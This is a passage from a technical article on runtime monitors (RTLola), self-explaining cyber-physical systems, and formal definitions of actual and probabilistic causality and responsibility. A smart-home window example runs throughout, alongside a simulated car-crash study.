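The symbol && means "and", and ! means "not". The expression `offset(by: -1)` fetches the previous value of a stream, and `defaults` supplies a value at the first reading, when there is no previous one. Suppose that all five readings arrive together every five minutes and that the room has been at 25 degrees all morning. At noon, the blinds open and the air conditioner stops.

| Time | Room (°C) | Window | warmer | opened | Alarm |
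|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 25.0 | shut | false | false | none |
| 12:05 | 26.3 | shut | true | false | two devices are heating |
| 12:10 | 27.4 | open | true | true | both |
| 12:15 | 27.1 | open | false | false | none |

None of the three controllers could have raised the first alarm alone. It comes five minutes before the window opens, which gives the owner time to close the blinds from her phone.

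The monitor can run for years without filling its memory because it keeps only a fixed number of past values. To find that number, an engineer draws an arrow from each stream to every stream in its equation and labels the arrow with how many steps back the equation refers to that stream. The largest label on any arrow into a stream is the number of past values the monitor has to keep for it. Here the monitor stores two past values, one for `room` and one for `window_open`. An engineer can calculate this before building anything and check that the monitor fits on a small chip.

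The same diagram determines the order of evaluation and exposes faulty definitions. RTLola rejects a specification if two streams each depend on the other's present value, because neither can be computed first. It allows a running total that refers to its own previous value, since that value already exists. The memory bound has a limit, however. In the tutorial's final example, a drone tracks any number of nearby aircraft, so the memory needed depends on how many are in view.

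Keeping so little data helps protect privacy, because the monitor can check whether anyone is at home without storing when they came and went. But it also means the monitor cannot retrieve earlier readings. When the alarm sounds at 12:10, the noon temperature is lost unless a recorder has kept it.

### Monitors in the air

The most thorough trials of RTLola have been on aircraft. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues developed monitors for the unmanned helicopters of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) (*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, 2020). They automatically translated the specification into a circuit for an FPGA, a configurable chip, so the monitor runs on its own hardware.

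Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* on three years of work with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft that aims for no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. Their monitors first read log files from test flights, then ran against a simulated aircraft, then on the real aircraft's hardware, and finally during flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. Every monitor went through at least two of these stages, but some never reached a flight. One monitor inferred the flight phase from rotor speeds and other readings. On old log files, it flagged moments for engineers to examine because the aircraft was in no clear phase.

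The main finding was that a specification could stay the same through all the stages, but the connection between monitor and aircraft had to be rebuilt for each. For example, log files arrived as tables, while live data came over a network. The team therefore put a translation layer between the monitor and the aircraft. Keeping the specification unchanged helps anyone who has to certify a monitor, because a changed one needs checking again. The finding does not show how many dangerous situations such monitors catch.

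RTLola can also calculate on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for data. Every second, one of the Volocopter examples computes the average altitude over the past minute and raises an alarm if it is above 300. Engineers can use the same feature, which the exoskeleton's recorder lacked, to detect that a sensor has stopped sending data, because the calculation does not depend on a new reading.

### What nobody specified

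A monitor checks what the specification contains, including its mistakes. The tutorial's first example should raise an alarm only when a drone is close to an obstacle and moving towards it. But the equation tests whether the previous distance was greater than *or equal to* the present one, so a drone hovering near the obstacle also sets off the alarm. The version of this example in *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) requires the distance to shrink. Another short example, in *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025), raises an alarm if the altitude changes by more than 10 between two readings. It assumes a previous altitude of zero at the start, so a drone switched on at an altitude of 200 immediately causes a false alarm. Both mistakes are harmless in a teaching example, but experts made them in specifications of only a few lines.

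Omissions are a worse problem, because a monitor detects only what somebody thought to check. A monitor that checked whether Uber's car braked for every object labelled "pedestrian" would have raised no alarm in Tempe, since the software never used that label. A trigger that counted how often an object's label changed within three seconds would have caught the problem. On the Lion Air plane, a one-line trigger would have caught the 21-degree difference between the left and right sensors. Such triggers are easy to write after an accident, but engineers who try to cover everything in advance will get more false alarms. Fear of false alarms led Uber to delay the car's braking.

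*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) observes that run-time checks detect violations without documenting why the system made its decision. In its example, a warehouse robot stops unexpectedly and a worker collides with it. The paper proposes to measure whether independent investigators can trace the evidence, reconstruct the decision, and follow the record without gaps in time. These measures concern later investigations, but an owner who has just received an alarm from a run-time check on her phone would like the reason immediately.

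### The MAB-EX loop

A working group at the 2019 Dagstuhl seminar noticed that nobody had a general design for systems that explain themselves while they run. Its members published one in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019). The design is called MAB-EX, for "monitor, analyse, build, explain", and is adapted from a loop that IBM designed for systems that adjust themselves.

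In one example, roadworks have narrowed a street to a single lane. Approaching cars register by radio with a controller, which signals each one to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the other side and the road ahead looks free.

1. *Monitor.* The software records which lane the car is in and how the controller answered.
2. *Analyse.* It decides whether anyone needs an explanation. Here a simple rule is enough: a car on the clear side has received a refusal. In other cases the occasion may be a question from the driver or a departure from the system's usual behaviour.
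3. *Build.* It looks for the reasons in an *explanation model*, which links events to the system's reactions. It finds that another car is coming through from the far side, and that an emergency vehicle has registered there and has priority.
4. *Explain.* It turns these reasons into something the recipient understands, such as a sentence on the driver's display.

The third step is usually the hardest, and Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways to do it. One is a tree with "vehicle stops" at the top and possible reasons below, each with a condition that the software can check and a ready-made sentence. Designers can attach such a tree to an existing system with few or no changes. In earlier experiments, explanations from such trees gave operators of autonomous underwater vehicles a more accurate idea of what the vehicles were doing and why. But engineers have to write the tree by hand and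 think of every reason in advance.

The other way uses the controller's own rules, with an explanatory sentence attached to each. If the driver asks why there is a priority vehicle, the software searches back through past states until it finds the message an ambulance sent to register. It could also run the rules forward to estimate when she will be allowed to pass, which a tree cannot do. The paper illustrates both designs on this one street and does not test them with drivers.

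The loop would also work in the house. There the explanation model consists of the formula for the room's temperature and V's threshold. For the build step, the software calculates the temperature for each of the four combinations of blinds and air conditioner, and concludes that either device would have been enough to open the window. Finding causes in longer and messier runs takes more than this comparison.

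*Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, a bachelor's thesis at Karlsruhe by Leue (2025), examined how complete the framework's design is. Leue collected 77 requirements for self-explaining systems from the literature and derived 21 more from the needs of users of a transport management system. The 77 covered everything the users needed, but the ones that MAB-EX had explicitly adopted did not. Because the thesis only compared lists of requirements, it does not show how well a finished system would serve its users.

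### Explanation models that go out of date

Writing a separate model for explanations takes a lot of work, and the result can contradict the model that engineers verified. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, Schwammberger and Klös (2022) propose extracting the explanation model from the verified one. They use timed automata, which are diagrams of states and moves that also contain clocks. Each move has a condition and an action, so the procedure records the condition as the reason for the action. It then removes whatever is irrelevant to the question or unusable by a given audience. Finally, an expert adds information the automaton lacks. For example, the automaton may show only that a car brakes when a variable b exceeds a constant c, and the expert has to add that c represents a traffic rule. Schwammberger and Klös illustrate the procedure with a controller for crossing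 junctions but have not implemented it.

A correct explanation model can become wrong when the system is updated. Suppose nobody revised the model after the update that raised V's threshold from 27 to 29 degrees. The next time both devices heat the room and the window opens, the explanation unit still reports that either device alone would have been enough, although the window now opens only if both act. The explanation is false, but it is clear and plausible, and the owner would pass a comprehension test on it.

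A cheap safeguard is to store with the model the software versions for which it is valid, and to withhold explanations when the log contains a different one. A monitor can help as well:

```
trigger (room > 27.0) != window_open "Window does not behave as the explanation model predicts"
```

On the first day when only the blinds are open, the room reaches 28 degrees, the window stays shut and the alarm goes off. A jammed window would also set off the alarm, so the alarm shows that the house isn't behaving as the model predicts, but not whether the fault is in the model or the house.

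Wear can also cause such disagreements. Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann (2024), in *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins*, give the example of a car that uses more fuel for the same distance as it gets older. They propose basing explanations on a *digital twin*, software that receives data from a physical system, represents it with models, and sends it commands. Its models describe the machine as it is now rather than as its designers imagined it. Some of the twin's knowledge takes the form "if this pattern occurs, take these actions and expect this result". The twin can compare the expected result with what happens, and repeated mismatches would suggest that its knowledge is out of date.

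The twin's explanation model combines descriptions of the system, plans of its processes, and the rules for choosing the twin's actions. Software would translate each source into a tree and merge branches with the same meaning, for instance when two sources contain the rule that a car must stop if its battery overheats. This works for models that proceed in distinct steps. According to Michael and colleagues, how to get explanations from continuous equations or AI models is still a research question. The room's formula is a continuous equation. With two switches, a designer can replace the formula with a table of four cases, but a table cannot capture sunshine that varies as clouds pass.

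### Homes with devices from several makers

The best-known architecture for a self-explaining home comes from Houzé and colleagues, and is summarised in a review by Beyer and colleagues. Each device has a local component that explains it. A central component called Spotlight collects the local components' output, infers how it fits together, and gives the resident a text explanation. Houzé and colleagues demonstrated the architecture in a smart-home scenario as a proof of concept. Such demonstrations are typical of the field, which has no accepted standard for evaluating self-explaining systems, so nobody can yet say whether Spotlight explains a house better than a digital twin or a simple tree would.

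The division into local components has a commercial advantage. V's maker could keep its source code secret and supply only a component that reports reasons, such as "room above 27 degrees".

Some makers will not supply even that. Blumreiter and colleagues expect that long-lived industrial systems will have to work alongside machines that cannot explain themselves, and suggest adding explainers that rely only on observation. In the house, such an explainer might find after a month that the window stayed shut at every reading up to 26.9 degrees and opened at every reading from 27.2 degrees. If V responds only to temperature, the threshold must lie between the two. If V also opens the window when the air is stale, the explainer will miss this rule until the air has been stale at least once. A maker can exploit this limit to hide how a system behaves. An observer who only ever saw the first 1,180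 seconds of the Nissan's drives could not have discovered that its emissions rise afterwards.

When a maker does supply reasons, they need checking too. If V's component reports "room above 27 degrees" while an independent thermometer shows 24, the central unit can reject the report. But it cannot detect a false reason that is consistent with the thermometer reading.

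## Finding the cause in a recorded run

Even with a complete trace of the noon run, the owner of the house still has to work out which of the recorded events made the window open. At the pedestrian crossing, it was enough to replay the run without the second button press. That test treats A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the legal term for it, the "but-for" test, and points out that it is not always sufficient.

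In the house, the window opens if V is running and S or T has heated the room: V and (S or T). V passes the test, since the window stays shut without it. S and T both fail, because if either were removed, the other would still have heated the room. The owner learns only that the window would have stayed shut if she had switched off the window controller, not why the room was hot.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

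The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that handles such cases, and updated it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 paper modified it again. All three versions describe a situation with variables and *structural equations*, which compute each variable from others. A model of the house needs five:

- S = 1 (blinds open) if the sun is out, otherwise 0
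- T = 1 (air conditioner off) if electricity is expensive, otherwise 0
- V = 1 (window controller running) if its main switch is on, otherwise 0
- R = 25 + 3S + 4T (room temperature)
- W = 1 (window open) if V = 1 and R > 27, otherwise 0

The sun, the price and the main switch lie outside the model and form its *context*. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. For example, S ← 0 keeps the blinds closed although the sun is out, so R becomes 29 and W remains 1. The equations work in only one direction, so cooling the room does not close the blinds, even though closing the blinds cools the room.

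Under the modified definition, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values for X with which the outcome would not have occurred, if one also holds some of the remaining variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

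AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, as Halpern remarks, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

V = 1 is a cause of the open window, because setting V to 0 shuts it. S = 1 alone is not a cause, because setting S to 0 leaves the window open, even with T or R held at its actual value. The same goes for T = 1. But setting both S and T to 0 keeps the room at 25 degrees and the window shut. Neither change is enough alone, so S = 1 and T = 1 together form a cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

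The 2001 and 2005 versions also let the analyst give other variables values they did not have. She can imagine that the air conditioner kept running, in which case whether the window opens depends on the blinds. S and T therefore each count as a cause by themselves. The choice of values has to be restricted, and the 2001 restrictions were too weak. In a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with another gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not.

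The verdicts also depend on V's threshold, which an update earlier changed from 27 to 29 degrees and which could drift to 28.4 through learning. V itself is a cause in every row.

| V opens the window above | With the blinds alone (28 °C) | With the air conditioner off alone (29 °C) | Causes, modified version | Causes, earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | opens | opens | S and T together | S; T |
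| 28.4 °C | stays shut | opens | T | T |
| 29 °C | stays shut | stays shut | S; T | S; T |

Unlike the earlier versions, the modified version distinguishes the case where either device was enough to open the window from the case where both were needed. This is useful to the owner because each cause in the fourth column is a minimal set of things she could have changed to keep the window shut. At 27 degrees she would have had to change both devices, while at 29 degrees changing either one would have worked.

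The earlier versions have another awkward feature, which Halpern illustrates with two companies that pollute a river. In the house example, this feature appears at 28.4 degrees. Suppose the air conditioner also has a half-power setting that adds 2 degrees instead of 4. At half power, the room would reach 30 degrees with the blinds open and 27 with them closed, so the blinds would decide the outcome. Under the earlier versions, S is now a cause, merely because T's device has an unused setting. Under the modified version, that setting makes no difference.

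Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

### When one device gets there first

On another day, the blinds opened at 12:00, the window opened at 12:40, and the air conditioner switched off at 13:00. The sun had caused the window to open before T had any effect. The but-for test still fails, because without S the air conditioner would have switched off at 13:00 anyway and the window would have opened a little later. Philosophers illustrate this kind of case with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

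The five-variable model can't tell the two devices apart here, since it says nothing about which of them opened the window. Following Halpern and Pearl's treatment of the bottle, one adds two variables:

- SW = 1 (heat from the sun opened the window) if V = 1 and S = 1
- TW = 1 (air-conditioner heat opened the window) if V = 1, T = 1 and SW = 0
- W = 1 if SW = 1 or TW = 1

In the recorded run, SW was 1 and TW was 0. Setting S to 0 while holding TW at its actual value, 0, makes SW 0, so the window stays shut and S is a cause. Setting T to 0 leaves SW at 1, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot make it 0. The window therefore still opens, so T is neither a cause nor part of one.

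Without the sun, the air conditioner would have opened the window. Holding TW at 0 is still justified, because the question is about this run, in which the air conditioner did not open it. But the value of TW comes from the time stamps. If T's clock is half an hour ahead, the air conditioner was already off when the window opened, and the record no longer supports TW = 0.

The owner could also avoid the problem by asking the narrower question of why the window was open at 12:40, rather than why it opened that day. S then passes the ordinary but-for test.

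### Choosing the variables

Adding variables can also change which devices count as causes in the original noon run, where both devices heated the room at once. T's maker might propose a model with a variable for "the air conditioner opened the window without help from the sun". This variable was 0 at noon, because the sun was helping. If it is held at 0, S is a cause and T is not a cause at all. S's maker can do the same with the devices exchanged. A neutral expert might include one variable for the sun alone, one for the air conditioner alone and one for both together, and then S and T are each a cause.

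All these models predict the same window position for every combination of S, T and V, so no experiment with the window can decide between them. Halpern, who compares a neutral and a one-sided model of a forest fire started by lightning and an arsonist, regards this as a strength, because people who use a model with a variable for how something happened presumably care about how it happened. This argument is reasonable for a single investigator with a definite question, but less satisfactory when two manufacturers are in dispute and each brings its own model.

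One safeguard is to fix the model before anything goes wrong. *Practical Causal Models for Cyber-Physical Systems* shows how to convert three kinds of diagram into a single Halpern–Pearl model: fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to combinations of failures; attack trees, which do the same for attacks; and timed failure propagation graphs, which also show how long a failure takes to spread. Because these diagrams are drawn during design, a maker cannot tailor them to a later accident. However, they contain only the failures that someone thought of, and three separate makers are unlikely to have drawn one for the air in the owner's room.

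### From a counterexample to a cause

When a model checker finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, which is a run that went wrong, much like one captured by a recorder. Baier and colleagues stress that a counterexample shows *that* the system fails but not *why*. The crossing's counterexample doesn't distinguish the second button press from the first, because it contains only what happened, and identifying a cause requires knowing what would have happened otherwise.

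Baier and colleagues survey several ways to close this gap. One technique for locating faults treats every entry in the counterexample as a variable, reverses entries and checks whether the altered trace still violates the specification. It doesn't recalculate later entries when an earlier one changes. In the crossing's last state, the cars have amber and the pedestrians have "walk". Reversing either entry removes the violation, so the technique would mark both. It would not mark the second press, because reversing that entry leaves the lights in the trace unchanged. The technique shows the engineer where the rule was broken, which helps in a trace of thousands of entries, but to trace the violation back to the button she has to run the model again without the second press.

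### Causes that stretch over time

Halpern's models exclude feedback. If the room's temperature affects the window, the window cannot also affect the temperature, even though opening a window cools a room. The usual solution is to use a separate variable for each moment, so that the temperature at 12:05 affects the window at 12:10, which affects the temperature at 12:15. The house monitor took five readings every five minutes, which makes 60 variables an hour, and the resulting cause may be a long list of moments. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, object that such a list is ambiguous. It doesn't show whether two listed events were each enough or worked only together, or whether a repeated event mattered once or every time.

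They therefore describe a cause as a property of the whole run, building on a theory by Coenen and others. Run A is at least as close to the recorded run as run B if every input changed in A is also changed in B. The cause is the set of all runs B for which B and every run at least as close to the recorded run as B show the effect.

In the noon case, with S, T and V as inputs, the window still opens if only S or only T changes, so these runs belong to the cause. Runs that change both S and T, or that switch off V, do not. The resulting formula is "V and (S or T)", which shows that either source of heat was enough. The window also opens in a run where the blinds are closed, the air conditioner is running and a guest's heater warms the room to 30 degrees. The heater played no part in what happened that day, so the same run without it is closer to the actual one. Because the window stays shut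 in that closer run, the run with the heater does not belong to the cause.

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that only this set meets three conditions. First, the recorded run shows both the cause and the effect. Second, for every run without the cause, there is a run at least as close to the recorded one that shows neither the cause nor the effect. Third, no narrower property meets the first two conditions.

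The advantage over a list of events appears in long runs. Model checkers often work with runs that never end. In such a run, if the air conditioner is always on and the blinds open every day, the window also opens every day. If the effect is "the window opens at least once", the cause is "the blinds open at least once". "The blinds open every day" would be too narrow, because keeping them closed for one day would not have kept the window shut on the others. If the effect is "the window opens again and again", the cause is "the blinds open again and again".

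The last example is a problem for the original theory, which tests only the runs closest to the recorded one. To stop the window opening again and again, the blinds must at some point close for good. Closing them a day later always gives a run closer to the recorded one, so there is no closest run to test and any candidate cause passes. The second of the three conditions avoids this because it requires a suitable run at least as close as any given one, rather than a closest run.

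Finkbeiner and colleagues present the first complete method for computing such causes from any effect that a finite automaton can describe, along with a prototype called CORP. The method outputs an automaton, a network of states that accepts exactly the input sequences belonging to the cause. This automaton is an explication in the strict sense, but few homeowners could read it.

The automaton that describes the cause can also be very large. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, prove that in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of states in the system and doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, with the size n of the effect's description. These are lower bounds on the automaton's size, so a better algorithm could not produce a smaller one. Effects usually have short descriptions, so the practical concern is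 the system's size. For example, 2ᵏ is 64 for a system with k = 6 states, like the crossing, and about a billion billion for one with 60.

Carelli and colleagues also found that some effects are easier to handle. If the effect is a safety property, meaning that any violation shows within a finite time, the cause is also a safety property. The cause also has the same type as the effect for effects that need to happen only once and for those that recur endlessly, but not for effects of the form "from some moment on, always". Simpler automata are enough for safety effects and for effects that need to happen only once. The theoretical benefit is modest, but engineers check these properties most often.

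### Causes that raise a probability

All these definitions assume that the same inputs always lead to the same result, or at least leave chance out of the analysis. But real systems are subject to chance events, such as passing clouds and random sensor failures. Probabilistic definitions call C a cause of E if E is more likely once C has happened: Pr(E | C) > Pr(E).

Suppose the blinds are open by noon on 40 per cent of days, and the window opens later on 90 per cent of those days. On another 10 per cent of days, the blinds are shut and the dishwasher is running, and the window opens on 20 per cent of those days. On the remaining half, it opens 10 per cent of the time. Overall, the window opens on 36 + 2 + 5 = 43 per cent of days, so open blinds raise the probability from 43 to 90 per cent. The inequality also holds in reverse, since the blinds were open on 84 per cent of the days when the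 window opened, compared with 40 per cent of all days. Baier and colleagues therefore also require the cause to come before the effect.

They distinguish several versions for Markov chains, models that give the probability of each possible next state. A *global* cause is a set of events that, taken as a whole, raises the probability of the effect. The open blinds and the dishwasher together form one, because the window opens on 38 of every 50 such days, or 76 per cent. A *local* cause requires every member of the set to raise the probability, which excludes the dishwasher, after which the window opens only 20 per cent of the time. The stricter *p-cause* requires that the effect have at least probability p after each member, and that practically every run with the effect contain a member beforehand. With p at 80 per cent, the open blinds are not enough, since they miss 7 of the 43 days on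 which the window opens. The designer would have to add a later sign that catches these days, such as a temperature just below the threshold and rising.

This last version suits a run-time monitor. It guarantees that an alarm is correct at least 80 per cent of the time and that the window practically never opens without an alarm. But a sign that appears late leaves less time to react.

Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, extended the idea to models that contain both chance and free choices, such as whether the owner goes out. They note that earlier work in formal methods had concentrated on Markov chains. Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022), in *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, compare causes by statistical measures such as recall, the share of effects that the cause precedes (84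 per cent for the blinds), and analyse how hard it is to find the best cause by each measure. Checking one candidate set in a Markov chain takes little computation, because it only requires solving linear equations, but twenty possible warning signs can form about a million sets. For local causes, one can test each sign separately instead.

However, a probability-raising cause is a general tendency. The 90 per cent figure covers all days with open blinds, so the owner cannot use it to determine whether the blinds caused the window to open today. Probability-raising causes are useful at design time and for early warning, but a claim for damages requires an actual cause.

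### The cost of the search

Finding actual causes in the Halpern–Pearl sense also takes a lot of computation. To test whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition, an analyst must find the right set of other variables to hold fixed. With 20 of them, she has 2²⁰ sets to choose from, again about a million. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete, which means that she can check a correct guess quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For causes with several variables, she must also show that no smaller set of those variables would do, which puts the problem in a somewhat harder class, D₁ᴾ. The earlier versions are harder still (Σ₂ᴾ-complete for 2001 and D₂ᴾ-complete for 2005), because every imagined situation requires a further search through its subsets.

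*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) describes this combinatorial growth as a problem that most work on causality in cyber-physical systems had not addressed. Abstraction-refinement starts from a coarse model and adds detail only where that model is not precise enough to answer the question.

### Thirty-two crashes of a simulated car

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, tried a guided search on a simulated car. A neural network, which they treated as a black box, steers the car along a track with round obstacles, using laser scans of what lies ahead. They used an automatic search to find 32 layouts in which the car crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles.

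For Elimelech and colleagues, an explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that still reproduces the crash when the others are removed. In the house, V and S would be one such set, and V and T another. These explanations differ from Halpern–Pearl causes, which under AC2 consist of things whose change would have prevented the outcome. Elimelech and colleagues leave that kind of explanation to later work.

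Researchers had previously used this method on image classifiers, where one can black out any pixel and see whether the label stays the same. It needed three changes for a car:

- **A fixed track.** One can remove an obstacle but not the road. The shape and width of the track therefore stay as they were, and every explanation takes them for granted.
- **Observed obstacles only.** A classifier receives the whole image at once, while the car meets its surroundings bit by bit. Obstacles beyond the scene of the crash cannot have influenced it, so they may not appear in the explanation. They can still rule one out, because a car that takes a different route in a rerun may run into them.
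- **The same type of failure.** In one of their examples, the car still crashes after the removal of an obstacle, but somewhere else. "The car crashed" is therefore too broad a description of the outcome. The exact path is too narrow, because the slightest change alters it. The researchers counted two crashes as the same if the car hit the same obstacle.

The exhaustive method tries every subset of the observed obstacles. The guided method first simulates random removals to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility. It then puts the obstacles back in order of estimated responsibility until the crash recurs, and looks for a smaller set among those it has put back. The table gives medians, and the guided method used 200 random removals.

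| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Simulations, exhaustive | Simulations, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

Two or three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce a crash, however many stood on the track. On simple tracks, the guided method's 200 preliminary runs outnumber the simulations the exhaustive method needs. The guided method starts to need fewer simulations somewhere between 9 and 12 obstacles, but it depends on a decent estimate. With only 100 preliminary runs, it needed 1,261 simulations at 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive method. With 200 preliminary runs and no final step, it needed only 207 simulations, but the median explanation grew from 3 obstacles to 7.5.

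Considering only observed obstacles greatly reduces the number of subsets on its own, from 32,768 for all fifteen obstacles to a median of 1,152. That median is exactly halfway between 2⁸ and 2¹¹, so the two middle cars in the group of eight had apparently detected 8 and 11 obstacles before they crashed. With a gap that wide, one or two layouts can change the median considerably.

Some of the same researchers published a larger test in October 2026. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier study for allowing obstacles only to be present or absent. They move obstacles instead of removing them, and rank an obstacle higher if a smaller shift is enough to avoid the crash. They used two simulators, with 100 crashes for each type of track and 10 to 14 obstacles, all of which the car had observed.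 Finding an explanation took fewer simulations with the new ranking than with the old one.

One of their crashes shows how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, yet 7, 8 and 9 alone are enough to reproduce it. Obstacle 0 is therefore a but-for cause, even though the crash also happens without it if the other unneeded obstacles are removed too. Each removal changes the car's route, and a second removal can undo the effect of the first. This does not happen in the house, because every source of heat makes the room warmer. Yaacov and colleagues add that a crash can have several minimal explanations, so the one an engineer receives may not be the only one.

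Sometimes part of a recorded signal is a more useful cause to report than an obstacle. Elimelech and colleagues mention earlier work that applied actual causality to the trajectories of cyber-physical systems, meaning their recorded signals over time. An analyst can cut a signal into intervals, replace the values in one of them and see whether the failure still occurs. The cause is then reported as a signal and a period, such as "the predicted path between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact". For the Uber crash, with one pedestrian on an almost empty road, this would be more informative than a list of objects. But the analyst has to decide which signals may count as causes and which replacement values are physically possible, and finer intervals require more simulations.

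### Objections and replies

All the results about the car come from rerunning a simulator, and Elimelech and colleagues assume that the same layout always produces the same run. On a real road, sensors are noisy, and other people react to what the car does. Volvo had to assume perfect sensors when it simulated variations of Elaine Herzberg's walk. An investigator can at least replay the recorded run unchanged to check whether the simulator reproduces the accident. If it doesn't, its results for altered runs are of little use. Even if it does, those results may be wrong, because there are no recordings of the altered runs to compare them with.

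Who or what counts as the cause can also depend on how the failure is described. By 1.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe, Uber's software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it then withheld braking for another second. That delay was not a but-for cause of the car hitting the pedestrian, but it probably was a but-for cause of the car hitting her at 39 miles per hour, because earlier braking would have reduced the speed. Elimelech and colleagues leave the choice of description to the user. The choice seems unavoidable, but whoever makes it should do so before seeing the results.

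Another objection is that the definition sometimes counts something as a cause when nobody would accept it as one. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a cup of coffee and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. Similarly, in a plant, a technician might stop the main pump only because the backup pump is running, so the water keeps flowing. With the main pump held at "stopped", removing the backup ends the flow, so under all three versions of the definition, starting the backup caused the water to keep flowing. But without the backup, the technician would never have touched the main pump. Halpern replies by ranking situations by how normal they are and ignoring those less normal than what happened, such as a technician stopping the only working pump. This gives the sensible answer, but somebody has to make and defend one more judgement, about what is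 normal.

Baier and colleagues raise a different doubt about Suzy and Billy. Both threw in the same way and with the same information, and only Suzy's better timing makes her the cause. Baier and colleagues therefore see reason to treat the two alike when assigning responsibility. The same is true of the devices in the house when the window opened at 12:40, because S was the cause only in that T came too late. An owner who responds by changing only the rule for the blinds will find the window open again the next time electricity is expensive.

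## Dividing responsibility among components and their makers

Suppose rain comes in through the open window after the noon run and damages the floor, which costs 1,200 euros to repair. Under Halpern's modified definition, the open window has two causes: V, and S together with T. All three makers can accept this list and still refuse to pay the owner. The makers of S and T can each blame the other's device, and V's maker can reply that its controller worked as the manual promised and that other devices had overheated the room. Nor can an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat tell from the list which product to change first. Researchers have therefore proposed numerical measures of how much each component contributed.

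### The degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters has degree 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If she wins by 11 to 0, five others must change sides before one vote matters, so each voter has degree 1/6.

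In the house, V has degree 1, since the window stays shut without it. The blinds matter only if the air conditioner is running, which takes one change, so S has degree 1/2. The same goes for T. (Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 definition of cause, under which S and T each count as a cause.)

These degrees add up to 2, which is possible because each describes one device separately. The owner would have to rescale them to divide a bill. The measure also considers only the smallest set of changes. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) object in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* that a component that matters in a single combination of three can outrank one that matters in hundreds of combinations of four.

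### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* comes from economics, where it divides a profit among the people who produced it together. To apply it to the house, let g(C) be 1 if the devices in group C could have kept the window shut by acting differently while the other devices acted as they did, and 0 otherwise. Then g(C) is 1 for every group that includes V and for the group of S and T. It is 0 for S alone, T alone and the empty group.

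Now let the devices change their behaviour one after another, and give the credit to the one whose change shuts the window.

| Order of the changes | Device that shuts the window |
|---|---|
| S, T, V | T |
| S, V, T | V |
| T, S, V | S |
| T, V, S | V |
| V, S, T | V |
| V, T, S | V |

V decides the outcome in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. S and T get 1/6 each. For n players, the formula is

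Sh(i) = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ g(C ∪ {i}) − g(C) ],

where the sum runs over all groups C that do not include player i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For V, the sum is 1/3 (nobody before it) + 1/6 (only S) + 1/6 (only T) + 0 (both) = 2/3.

The shares add up to one because exactly one device tips the result in each order. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues prove this in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* for any failed run of a system that could have avoided the failure, and note that other measures of the same family lack this property. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives equal weight to every group of other devices. V tips the result for three of the four possible groups, and S and T for one each, so their shares add up to 5/4.

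| Measure | V | S | T | Sum | V's part of the bill after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | €600 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | €720 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | €800 |

All three put V first, but the choice between them is worth up to 200 euros to its maker. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four axioms, which *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to the division of a risk among individual actions:

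- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who contribute the same to every group get the same share.
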